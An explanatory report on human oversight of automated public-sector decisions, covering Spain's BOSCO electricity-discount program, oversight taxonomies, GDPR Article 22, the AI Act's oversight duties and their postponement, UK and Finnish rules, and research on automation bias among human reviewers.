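# Human oversight bodies for high-risk automated decisions in national regulators

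## What a human oversight body is

A human oversight body is a standing group of people with a mandate to review automated decisions or the system that makes them. An automated decision is a decision about a person or a firm that a computer system makes, or largely determines, whether the system follows fixed rules or a model that has learned from data. Public authorities use such systems to decide on benefits, visas and much else, and laws increasingly require that people can review the results. A committee of experts attached to the authority is one way to organise that review. It matters most for high-risk decisions, the ones that can seriously affect someone's health, safety, rights or livelihood. (In the European Union's AI Act, a regulation of 2024, "high-risk" is also a legal category with a definition of its own.)

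### A refused electricity discount

Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills, and a government program called BOSCO checks who qualifies. One complaint about BOSCO came from a retired widow who had applied under the means test and was entitled to the discount under the regulations (Free Software Foundation Europe [FSFE], 2026). She turned to Civio, a Madrid non-profit that investigates failings in the public sector. In 2019, Civio revealed that errors in BOSCO were keeping eligible people from the aid. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* describes the six years of legal battles that followed before the group won access to the program's complete code.

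Published accounts of the affair mention no panel that reconsidered the widow's claim, but the ministry could have kept a small standing committee of people who knew benefit law and software. They would have read her file, seen that the refusal was wrong and set it aside, which is an override. They might then have granted the discount themselves (substitution) or sent the claim back for the ministry to decide again (remittal). A good committee would also have wanted to know why the program failed her, since the same fault had presumably affected other people who never complained.

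Under the AI Act, the provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. A ministry that commissions a program for its own use can be both.

### The regulator as user and as supervisor

A regulator may use software for its own decisions, as the Spanish ministry did. Australia's workplace regulator, the Fair Work Ombudsman, is a mild example. APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Ombudsman* (2026) reproduces the regulator's statement that its AI is "strictly advisory" and that staff verify every output and make all decisions about compliance, enforcement and entitlements. The statement does not show how thoroughly staff check the outputs.

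A regulator may also supervise software that others use. The Open Government Partnership, an international alliance of governments and civil society groups, says that data protection authorities do this for algorithmic decisions in many countries. In a medical setting, according to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, such a supervisor can order retraining or re-certification, restrict or withdraw approval, impose reporting duties, or require the organisation to change how it works.

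Those powers act on the system or on the organisation behind it. A supervisor that withdrew approval from BOSCO would stop the wrong refusals, but the widow would not get her discount until someone reopened her file. A committee inside the authority that uses the software can reopen her file, but must then judge its own colleagues' work. One authority can both supervise such software and use it, and a mandate that does not specify which role it covers can cause confusion.

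### Two ways to classify human involvement

Johann Laux, who studies the law of human oversight at the Oxford Internet Institute, calls oversight first-degree if the human could have changed the initial output, and second-degree if the human can only correct a decision that already exists. A benefits officer who reads the software's recommendation before any letter goes out, and is free to depart from it, is a first-degree overseer. The imagined Spanish panel is second-degree, so the widow pays the full electricity price until the review ends.

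On paper, much of the human involvement in government is first-degree. *The Use of Algorithmic Systems by Public Administrations* describes systems that mostly still inform a human decision rather than replace it.

Laux has since reworked the distinction with Kevin Baum of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), which defines two phrases that people in the field use loosely. A human "in the loop" is constitutive, meaning that the process cannot produce an effective decision without the human's contribution. A human "on the loop" is corrective, meaning that the process produces decisions by default but the human can prevent, modify or override them. Baum and Laux compare the former to a gate and the latter to a switch. On an influential scale of automation levels, this break appears as an ordinary step between levels 5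 and 6. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes in time.

The two schemes overlap but can classify the same case differently. Suppose an official has until midnight to stop a refusal letter. Laux's earlier test is based on timing, and it classifies this as first-degree oversight because the official can change what the applicant is first told. The newer taxonomy is based on what happens when the human does nothing, and it classifies the same arrangement as corrective because the letter would still go out. This causal test is probably more revealing for an authority with a backlog. When officials must approve each decision, overwork creates a queue that somebody notices, but when decisions take effect unless an official stops them, overwork lets them all through.

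Baum and Laux also divide corrective involvement by time. Synchronous oversight can stop a particular decision before it takes effect, even if the review happens in batches. Asynchronous oversight reviews past decisions, in weekly audits for example, and changes how the system behaves from then on. Anticipatory oversight sets limits before the system runs. Some writers also describe a human "over the loop", which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains as setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance.

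### How it differs from its neighbours

Many institutions already examine official decisions, but an oversight body in the full sense examines both individual cases and the system, and can change the result.

| | Single cases? | The system? | Can it change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case officer | Yes | Often not | Yes, before the decision issues |
| Ethics advisory board | No | Yes, usually as a project | No, it advises |
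| Ombudsman | Yes, on complaint | Sometimes, by investigation | Usually only by recommendation |
| Auditor | Samples at most | Yes | No, it reports |
| Court | Yes, if someone sues | When a case turns on it | Yes |
| Full oversight body | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These are typical answers, and national law varies. The case officer's row may be surprising, because the person handling a file does not always know how the tool works. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) examines the Canadian immigration department's impact assessment for the software that sorts visitor visa applications. The assessment states that officers will not know the sorting rules or receive information about the system's analysis. This has the sensible purpose of keeping the officers' judgement free of the software's influence, but it also leaves them badly placed to notice when the sorting has gone wrong. Canada's National Research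 Council separately peer-reviewed the system, which is closer to an auditor's work.

Ombudsmen who handle individual complaints have also begun to examine automated systems as a whole. France's Defender of Rights (2025), for example, published a report on algorithms in public services after earlier reports on automated discrimination and biometrics. Such reports can change policy, but they do not overturn individual refusals.

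Courts have the strongest powers but the narrowest scope. *Case 3* (Zußner, 2026) explains that in Austria a person can challenge an authority's algorithmic decision for unlawfulness before the administrative court, but must state which rights the decision infringed. This is hard for someone who cannot see how the software reached its answer. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), a study of American agencies, found that early benefit systems lacked the audit trails that would have helped people reconstruct the reasons for decisions. In a ruling of 11 September 2025 that Wisner Glusko (2025) treats as a turning point, the Spanish Supreme Court obliged the state to give Civio the source code of BOSCO, which checks eligibility for an electricity discount. The case concerned access to the code and did not directly decide anyone's discount.

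### Three hard cases

Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone systematically prepared and well placed to monitor a process and intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. By this definition, an official who must sign every output is not overseeing the process, because signing is a step the process needs in order to run. This seems slightly too strict in practice, because an official who really reads the files will stop some bad decisions, and Laux's earlier scheme would count that as first-degree oversight. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, but they warn of conflicts of interest and of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. Koulu (2020) had already warned in *Proceduralizing control and discretion* that human oversight can become "an empty procedural shell" that justifies automation and protects nobody. Even if signing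 counts as oversight, the official is not an oversight body, but one person inside the process without a mandate to question it.

A committee that approves only the system's rules is harder to classify. The closest real example is the Fundamental Rights Guidance Board for ETIAS, the EU's planned travel authorisation for visitors who need no visa. ETIAS will screen applications against rules and risk indicators. The board, created by EU law, advises on those rules but cannot approve or reject them. According to Frontex's *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board*, its five members come from data protection and fundamental rights bodies. They regularly appraise the effect on rights and issue recommendations to a separate Screening Board.

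Baum and Laux call such a committee's choice anticipatory oversight if people revise it after inspecting how the system behaves, and design if nobody can revisit it during the system's life. The ETIAS board seems to provide anticipatory oversight, since FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, reports that the board has discussed evaluations of the screening rules both before and after use. So it is an oversight body under the definition given at the start, which requires only a mandate to review decisions or the system. It is a partial one, because it gives advice and has no mandate to reopen an individual traveller's refusal. It also has not had a live system to watch. Euronews reported another postponement in August (*Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again*, 2026), and Rowland found in October that there was still no launch date (*ETIAS*, 2026).

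A panel that hears only appeals sees single cases and can change them, so it is second-degree in Laux's terms and fairly clearly an oversight body. It fits the causal taxonomy less well. Baum and Laux describe asynchronous oversight as improving future decisions without changing past ones, whereas an appeal panel corrects a past decision and may not affect future ones. The taxonomy can still accommodate the panel if the appeal is treated as the last stage of the decision process. That works when a refusal has no effect until the appeal is over, but not when a benefit stops on the day of the decision letter.

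A panel that hears only appeals never sees the cases of people who do not appeal, and they may be the people least able to cope with a wrong refusal. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes the general point that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, so appointing competent reviewers is not enough. Its routing experiment covered one task and one model, and observed no reviewers, so it illustrates the point more than it proves it. A panel can also correct the same mistake for years. In *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, a study of benefit decisions made by humans, the British law reform group JUSTICE found no apparent process for learning why so many were overturned on appeal. If a faulty rule in a program causes the refusals, a panel without access to the program will keep correcting them one at a time.

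### Fixed rules can do the same harm

The widow's story could have happened without artificial intelligence. BOSCO checks whether applicants meet set requirements, and a program can get that wrong because someone wrote a condition badly. *The Automated Administrative State* found American benefit systems in which programmers had embedded wrong rules, mostly through error or inattention. The systems then cut or ended people's benefits without explanation. In 2016 Arkansas decided to replace nurses' home visits with an algorithm that assessed how much care disabled residents needed. The paper reports that the algorithm reduced an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems".

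AI law may not apply to such programs. The AI Act covers systems that infer from their input how to generate an output, and its preamble excludes those that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) repeat the exclusion but count some rule-based systems without machine learning as AI, including early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which draw conclusions from knowledge that specialists have encoded. A plain eligibility checker like BOSCO probably falls outside the Act, though the guidelines are not binding and call for an assessment of each system.

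Other legal texts have a wider scope. The European Law Institute's model rules for public authorities apply to any computational process that makes a decision or supports a human one, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Under Chinese law, according to the comparative study *Case 1 Denial of a Bonus* (2026), a person can seek review of an automated refusal whether the algorithm is deterministic or learned. The wider scope is better for an oversight body, because a committee whose mandate covered only "AI" might have had to refuse the widow's case.

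### How rare such bodies are

No national regulator appears to have a standing committee that reviews its individual automated decisions, examines the system behind them and can change their outcomes. The purpose-built bodies that come closest are mostly Australian, and all of them are advisory.

The Australian government announced a federal AI Review Committee in June 2026. Its six members are all senior officials, including the Privacy Commissioner and the tax office's chief data officer, and the Digital Transformation Agency chairs it. The committee gives non-binding advice on new uses of AI that remain high-risk after safeguards, and on uses that an agency finds especially sensitive, complex or novel (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026). It can also advise on a serious incident once the agency concerned has finished its own response, but its remit does not cover individual decisions.

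New South Wales goes further by requiring agencies to refer a system to the state's committee when the official assessment rates it as high or critical risk. The committee includes independent experts as well as public servants, but Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee* says agencies keep full authority over what they then do. Western Australia has a similar board, which reviews and advises on the risks of AI projects, according to the WA Government's *AI Advisory Board* (2025). Australia's 2024 national framework asked other governments only to "consider" review bodies or AI risk committees for high-risk settings, as quoted in iTnews' *Data and Digital Ministers agree to national AI framework*.

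Meta's Oversight Board is a private-sector example of a standing panel that overturns individual decisions of a partly automated system. It hears appeals over posts on Facebook and Instagram, and in 2022 it restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta's moderation system had removed.

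## What the law requires of human reviewers

Most of the law on human review specifies which decisions individual reviewers must look at, at what stage, and what they must be able to change. Since its focus is on individual reviewers rather than full oversight bodies, the absence of such bodies is not surprising.

### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

The most general rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The processing need not involve AI, so Article 22 can cover a fixed-rule program such as BOSCO. But the GDPR protects only human beings, so a company has no right to a human reviewer under Article 22 when a regulator automatically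 refuses it a licence.

An organisation may still decide by computer alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it. For contracts and consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Public authorities usually rely on legal authorisation, for which Article 22 requires only that the authorising law contain "suitable measures" to protect the person. The GDPR's preamble lists human intervention as a safeguard in every case, but a preamble cannot create a right by itself. A benefit claimant's access to a human reviewer therefore depends mostly on national legislation.

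In 2018, Europe's data protection authorities, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, adopted guidelines on what counts as a "solely" automated decision. The guidelines largely prevent an authority from avoiding the rules on such decisions by putting an official between the software and the letter. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture. It must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. If an official routinely passes on the computer's answer without influencing it, the decision is still solely automated.

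The guidelines set almost the same test for second-degree oversight, in which a human reviews a decision later at the person's request, and add that this reviewer should consider any new information the person supplies. But meaningful human involvement before the decision, or first-degree oversight, takes the decision out of Article 22, whereas later review is a safeguard for a decision that stays within it.

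Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an official meets this test. One who agrees with the software in 99 cases out of 100 may be reviewing carefully or may have stopped reading the cases, and the guidelines give no threshold for telling the two apart.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it even harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions by involving a person. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated people's credit scores, and lenders then decided whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. By the same logic, if benefits officers nearly always follow a risk score, calculating that score could be the legally relevant decision, even if an officer's name is on the letter. Because the ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, it is plausible but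 not settled that it also covers scores an authority produces for its own staff.

Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it in the Digital Omnibus package. The new wording would clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even when a human could have made it, which matters more to companies than to regulators. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that national governments settled their negotiating position on the package's data protection changes on 21 October 2026. The next day, White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that the Council was heading into talks with the other EU institutions. In mid-November, netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* still described the GDPR amendments as planned, so the 2018 version of Article 22 remains the law.

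### What the AI Act adds

Article 22 does not cover the large group of systems that only advise an official who really makes the decision, but the AI Act covers many of them. Its Annex III lists sensitive uses that make a system high-risk, including checking eligibility for public benefits, and a listed system can be high-risk even if a human makes every decision. A provider can avoid the classification if the listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

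The provider's duties come first. Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, under which the provider must supply the system in such a way that the overseers can:

- understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies, such as a sudden jump in refusals
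- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly, for instance by knowing whether a score of 80 is a probability or a rank
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt.

These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a simple tool may need less. The requirement on automation bias is modest, because an overseer can know about the bias and still have it. Article 14 concerns what a system's design allows an overseer to do, so a system can comply fully even if its overseer never overrides anything.

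The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority that supervises the market.

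Suppose a ministry buys software that scores benefit claims. The provider must make it possible to override a score. It must also build oversight measures into the software, identify measures for the ministry to carry out, or do both. But if a manager at the ministry counts every override against the reviewing officer, the officer lacks authority in practice, and only the ministry can fix that. A ministry that develops its own software has the provider's duties as well as its own.

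One weakness in this division of responsibilities between provider and deployer is that the provider identifies the measures the deployer should take, although it may sell to dozens of agencies and know nothing about their backlogs or staff. The deployer knows its own circumstances, and is free to organise its resources to carry out the provider's measures. A conscientious ministry can do more than the instructions require, but Article 26 gives others little reason to.

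Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. That minimum is short for reviewing past decisions, since a panel that hears an appeal in the eighth month after a decision could find that the ministry has lawfully deleted the logs.

Neither article entitles someone who has been refused a benefit to have an overseer look at their case. They must still rely on the GDPR or national administrative law for that.

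### Two people for one face match

Article 14(5) is the only provision of the Act that sets a minimum number of overseers. It covers remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The two need not be strangers to the operation. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows them to come from one or more organisations and to include the person operating the system. The camera operator can therefore be one of the two, with a colleague as the other. An authority could also give the second check to an outsider, which would make it more independent, but it has no obligation to do so. (Whether a second checker catches many errors is an empirical matter for the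 next section.)

The two-person requirement is the Act's most specific oversight rule, but it has a wide exception. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The exception is not automatic, but it means the rule may not apply to police and border forces, who are obvious users of such systems and in whose hands a mistaken match can do the most damage.

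Article 26(10) is less well known and arguably stricter. It applies when police use such a system on recorded material in a targeted search for someone suspected or convicted of a crime. They need authorisation, in advance or within 48 hours, from a court or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to judicial review. They do not need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. If authorisation is refused, they must stop the search at once and delete the personal data linked to it. This power to refuse is the closest the Act comes to requiring an oversight body, because it lets somebody outside the investigation end the use of the system. However, a single judge can give the authorisation, and that judge does not review the system's other results.

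### When these duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Its preamble says that technical standards, other guidance and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were all late. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, explains that legislators separated the AI amendments from the rest of the Digital Omnibus and fast-tracked them to beat the old deadline, which they did by six days.

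| Type of high-risk system | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| New system for a use listed in Annex III, such as benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| New system in a product covered by Annex I, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| System already on the market before the relevant date, then significantly redesigned | The redesign |
| System already on the market before the relevant date, intended for public authorities and not redesigned | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

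According to the postponing regulation's preamble, the extra time for older systems applies to a type and model of system. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit before the relevant date, later units with the same design also benefit. A ministry could apparently install a system in 2029 and have until August 2030 to comply, if the same model was on sale in 2027. Cooley, another law firm, lists August 2030 as the deadline for all high-risk systems intended for public authorities. That is probably too generous, because the date appears in a paragraph about systems already on the market. A public authority that introduces a newly designed benefits system in 2028 should expect the duties to apply immediately.

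A related right, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*, is outside the postponed part of the Act and so technically began on the general start date of 2 August 2026. It lets people obtain an explanation of a decision based on the output of most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But Commission officials had told national delegates, in slides circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), that the right has no practical effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply, because no system is legally high-risk before then. The final regulation postponed those classification rules too.

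The AI Act's general duty on AI literacy, meaning staff's understanding of AI, has applied since February 2025, but legislators have softened it so that organisations must support literacy without having to guarantee any individual's level. Article 26 retains more specific competence and training requirements for people who oversee high-risk systems (Lewis Silkin, 2026). Because Article 26 has been postponed, the Act currently sets no minimum competence for the person who checks a benefits algorithm. The GDPR guidelines fill part of that gap, though only for decisions that would otherwise be solely automated.

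The delay could still be useful, because the amended Act adds Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines. The Commission must pay particular attention to the needs of local public authorities, among others. The guidelines would be the natural place to explain what "authority" means for an official with a manager and a target to meet.

### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

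The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. For most personal data, an organisation may now make significant decisions by automated means alone, even if none of the exceptions in the old Article 22 applies, as long as it provides safeguards.

Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This puts into statute roughly the test that the EU guidelines had reached by interpretation. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Because the test looks at human involvement in taking the decision, even an excellent appeal panel does not make the original decision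 any less automated.

Article 22B keeps tighter limits on sensitive data such as health records. An organisation may use such data in a significant, solely automated decision only if the person explicitly consents, or if there are reasons of substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or has a basis in law. These limits would normally apply to a disability benefit claim.

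Under Article 22C, the organisation must tell people about significant decisions that are solely automated and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The UK rules permit automation more freely than the EU's, but for public authorities their safeguards are firmer in one respect. They apply to all such decisions, including those authorised by legislation, whereas the EU's Article 22 expressly guarantees human intervention only for decisions based on contract or consent.

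Article 22D lets ministers make regulations that specify when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful, and that add to the safeguards. Much depends on how they use this power, because they could stop rubber-stamping or declare fairly minimal checking sufficient.

### The duty to inquire before relying on AI

The UK articles impose no safeguards when an official takes a program's advice and then makes a meaningful decision. An older principle of public law may apply instead. It requires a decision-maker to ask the right question and "take reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information" needed to answer it. Lord Diplock stated the principle in 1976, when the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against an education secretary who had ordered Tameside council to carry out a plan for comprehensive schools.

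Applied to AI, the argument is that an official who only reads the output has not acquainted themselves with the information. An official who sees "high risk" on a screen cannot know how much weight to give it without some idea of what data the tool used, how often it is wrong about similar cases and what it leaves out. If nobody has inquired into these things, the decision may be unlawful even if the official was free to depart from the advice. The law firm Browne Jacobson applies the principle to local councils, and warns that a council may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain where the key inputs came from or how good they are.

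Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) assesses two tools used in British asylum work against public law, data protection law and equality law. One of them summarises interviews. If the summary leaves out an arrest that the applicant mentioned on page 30 of the transcript, a caseworker who reads only the summary will not know about it. The caseworker has genuinely made the decision, so there may be no objection under data protection law, but the Tameside objection is strong.

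However, there is a serious argument that the duty is quite weak. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court confirmed that the public body decides how far to inquire. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought the inquiry sufficient. A caseworker with a full list of interviews also could not be expected to audit a language model.

The most workable answer is probably that the authority must inquire into the tool and the official into the case. A 2020 Court of Appeal ruling on live facial recognition supports this, but only by analogy, because it concerned the statutory duty to consider equality rather than Tameside. The court held that South Wales Police had breached that duty because they had never satisfied themselves that their software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. The police had argued that people always checked a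 match before anyone acted on it, but the court did not accept this as a substitute for examining the software.

### Finland's rules for automated administration

Finland has passed the kind of national law that the GDPR requires for automated public decisions. New chapters of its Administrative Procedure Act and Public Information Management Act came into force on 1 May 2023. Finnish Customs applies them at a scale that makes human approval of every case unrealistic. It issued about 13.7 million decisions in 2024, and software made about 98% of them without a person checking or approving the result.

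Customs automates a matter only if it needs no case-by-case judgement, or if an official has already made that judgement and released the matter for automatic completion. The software must follow rules that people have defined in advance. A model that derives its own rules from data probably could not meet that requirement, and Customs uses no learning AI for these decisions.

Customs also uses automation almost entirely to approve declarations and applications. If it cannot accept one, it hears the customer and an official issues the decision. As narrow exceptions, software can reject a request to invalidate an import declaration before clearance, and can close a matter that has lapsed because the customer did nothing. Software never imposes sanctions.

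This goes further than the general law. The Administrative Procedure Act, as Customs describes it, requires access to administrative review or something comparable when an automated decision refuses a claim or concerns another party. This requirement implies that the Act allows automated refusals. In an administrative review, the authority is asked to reconsider its decision. This is also how Finnish customers get the human intervention that the GDPR envisages. Since January 2024, the Customs Act has let software decide some review requests too, but only in the customer's favour, and an official always issues adverse review decisions.

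Before introducing an automated process, Customs must adopt an implementation decision assessing whether the process meets the legal conditions. It publishes these decisions with the reasons, the supporting documents and the name of the decision-maker. Staff also take some suitable cases out of automated processing and handle them manually, selecting them partly at random and partly by risk. In Baum and Laux's terms, the implementation decision looks like anticipatory oversight, as long as Customs revisits it when the process turns out to work badly.

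Under Customs' practice, the decision to refuse the Spanish widow the discount would have gone to an official before it reached her. That is considerably better than having to find a campaigning organisation afterwards. However, the model suits customs declarations better than disability claims, many of which need individual judgement. It also depends on the authority correctly identifying in advance which matters don't need individual judgement. BOSCO's designers presumably thought eligibility for the discount could be decided mechanically.

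### What room the laws leave for a committee

None of these laws requires a standing committee. The European Commission has told companies that the AI Act does not require any particular internal governance. Article 26 leaves deployers, including public authorities, similar freedom to organise their resources. A regulator may therefore set up a committee, but the laws affect what it can usefully do.

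Under the GDPR, human intervention must come "on the part of the controller", the organisation responsible for the data. The UK's Article 22C uses the same phrase. A committee inside the authority easily meets this requirement, and an outside panel probably does too if it acts on the authority's behalf. A committee that only advises does not by itself satisfy the EU guidelines, which require a reviewer to have authority to change the decision. The GDPR normally gives an organisation one month to tell people what it has done about a request under Article 22, though this can be extended by two months. A committee that meets quarterly would often miss the one-month deadline.

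The AI Act requires that overseers be able to intervene while the system is in use and stop it, which a committee cannot do between meetings. An authority would need someone on duty with the power to stop the system, and could leave the committee to review contested cases and patterns of error. For remote biometric identification, two people must verify a match separately, so a joint committee discussion would not be enough.

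Article 26 also leaves unclear whether every overseer needs the competence, training and authority it requires, or whether a group can pool them. A benefits lawyer and a data scientist might oversee a system very well together even if neither could do so adequately alone. Allowing members to pool these qualities seems more sensible for a committee, but until the Commission or a court confirms that reading, a cautious authority would train every member in both the law and the system.

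In the UK, a committee could do much of the inquiry required under the Tameside argument by testing a tool once on behalf of hundreds of officials. This would help only if those officials learned what the committee had found, for example that a summarising tool tends to omit arrests.

Finnish Customs has less scope to involve outside experts in reviews, because a customs official must issue any adverse review decision. The experts could only advise that official. They would probably be more useful earlier, examining the processing rules before Customs adopts an implementation decision and the software starts applying them to millions of declarations.

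## Whether a committee catches more errors than one reviewer

European and British law both rely on human reviewers to notice when a computer is wrong. If single reviewers usually miss these errors, a committee might catch more of them, or it might also miss them and cost more. There is a lot of research on single reviewers, most of it discouraging, but very little on groups, so the case for a committee depends partly on arithmetic.

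### Green's argument against human oversight policies

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan makes the best-known case against relying on human review. He collected 41 policy documents from around the world, including 23 laws and bills. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 stress officials' discretion to depart from the computer's advice, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

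He argues that all these policies assume people can oversee algorithms, but the evidence shows they mostly cannot. He concludes that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because the promise of a human check reassures people about software they might otherwise reject. The promise also shifts blame from the leaders who chose the software to the staff who operate it.

One of Green's examples is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. The court upheld the sentence under appeal because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score that never changes a sentence is useless. If the court doubted the tool's accuracy, it should have examined the tool more closely.

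His example of misplaced blame comes from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false face match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work and said facial recognition had not failed, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green's claim about what policies assume is broadly right, though some drafters were aware of the problem. He notes that several guidance documents mention over-reliance on computers, and the AI Act names automation bias. His conclusion is harder to establish, because it implies that some agencies would have abandoned or improved their software if the law had not let them rely on human review instead. His cases show officials using human review as a defence, but an agency short of money might have bought the software anyway.

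Green uses "human oversight" more narrowly than his title suggests, to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output. He explicitly distinguishes this from collective arrangements such as people's councils and public task forces. But he extends his argument to review on request, partly because a later reviewer is still bad at judging the computer's output. A standing committee escapes that criticism only if groups judge outputs better than individuals do.

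### What experiments have found

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. A benefits officer makes an error of omission by overlooking an unpaid entitlement because the software raised no alert, and an error of commission by cutting a payment on the software's advice when the file contradicts it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the bias is much older than current AI, has a long record in aviation, and arises from technical, psychological, social and normative causes that interact. This interaction probably explains why training helps less than one would hope. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the output.

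Green's own experiments with Yiling Chen, published in 2019, were an early test with predictive algorithms. The two recruited members of the public online to predict, for example, whether a defendant released before trial would miss court or reoffend. Only some participants saw an algorithm's risk score. Seeing the score could improve people's predictions, but participants were poor judges of when the algorithm was wrong, and they typically made the predictions worse when they departed from it. They also showed racial bias in how they used the scores. The participants were lay people whose predictions had no consequences, and the algorithms are now old.

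Experts also make worse decisions when an automated recommendation is wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, describes two experiments with medical professionals in its briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI's suggested classification beside each. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience. In a 2021 study, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose worse when a wrong recommendation came with a limited explanation that was easy to understand, which is a problem for laws that treat explanations as a remedy.

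A larger experiment from 2025 found a different weakness. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied 1,400 professionals making recruitment and lending decisions, some with an AI system's recommendations and some without. One of the systems used was built to reduce bias and the other was not. According to the EDPS, the professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Inattention therefore cannot be the whole explanation, because some reviewers were considering what they thought their employer wanted. Three colleagues with the same employer may well share that view.

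The broadest evidence is a review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues. It found that, on average, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone, with the losses in decision tasks. Combining them lowered performance when the AI alone was better than people and raised it when it was not. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the review to criticize vague claims about humans "in the loop", and infer that better models may lead to worse combined results.

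Review can help, but mainly when reviewers have information the software lacks. For a benefits authority, this probably means unusual cases in which the decisive fact is not in the data. The field evidence is mixed. An evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff overrode many of its errors. Police in London judged face matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were. American judges depart freely from risk scores, but often to detain people who would have been released based on their scores.

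Green does allow for improvement, citing experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm if they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. Either a committee or a single reviewer could easily adopt that rule.

### Poland's job centres

Poland is one of the clearest cases of reviewers who could override a computer but almost never did. From 2014, its job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. About a third of the unemployed were in the third profile, which gave access to very little help. The program calculated a score from 24 items. Eight were already in the job centre's records, and a counsellor filled in the rest during an interview.

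Counsellors could change the resulting profile. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report early ministry figures showing that counsellors did this in only 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of them had used the option at least once.

Lack of time is part of the explanation. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and by December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or roughly 20 seconds per question. An override took longer because the counsellor had to type a justification. The screen also displayed a highlighted reminder that the system recorded every change, and the ministry could inspect the changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. According to the EDPS, managers in some offices discouraged or prohibited overrides.

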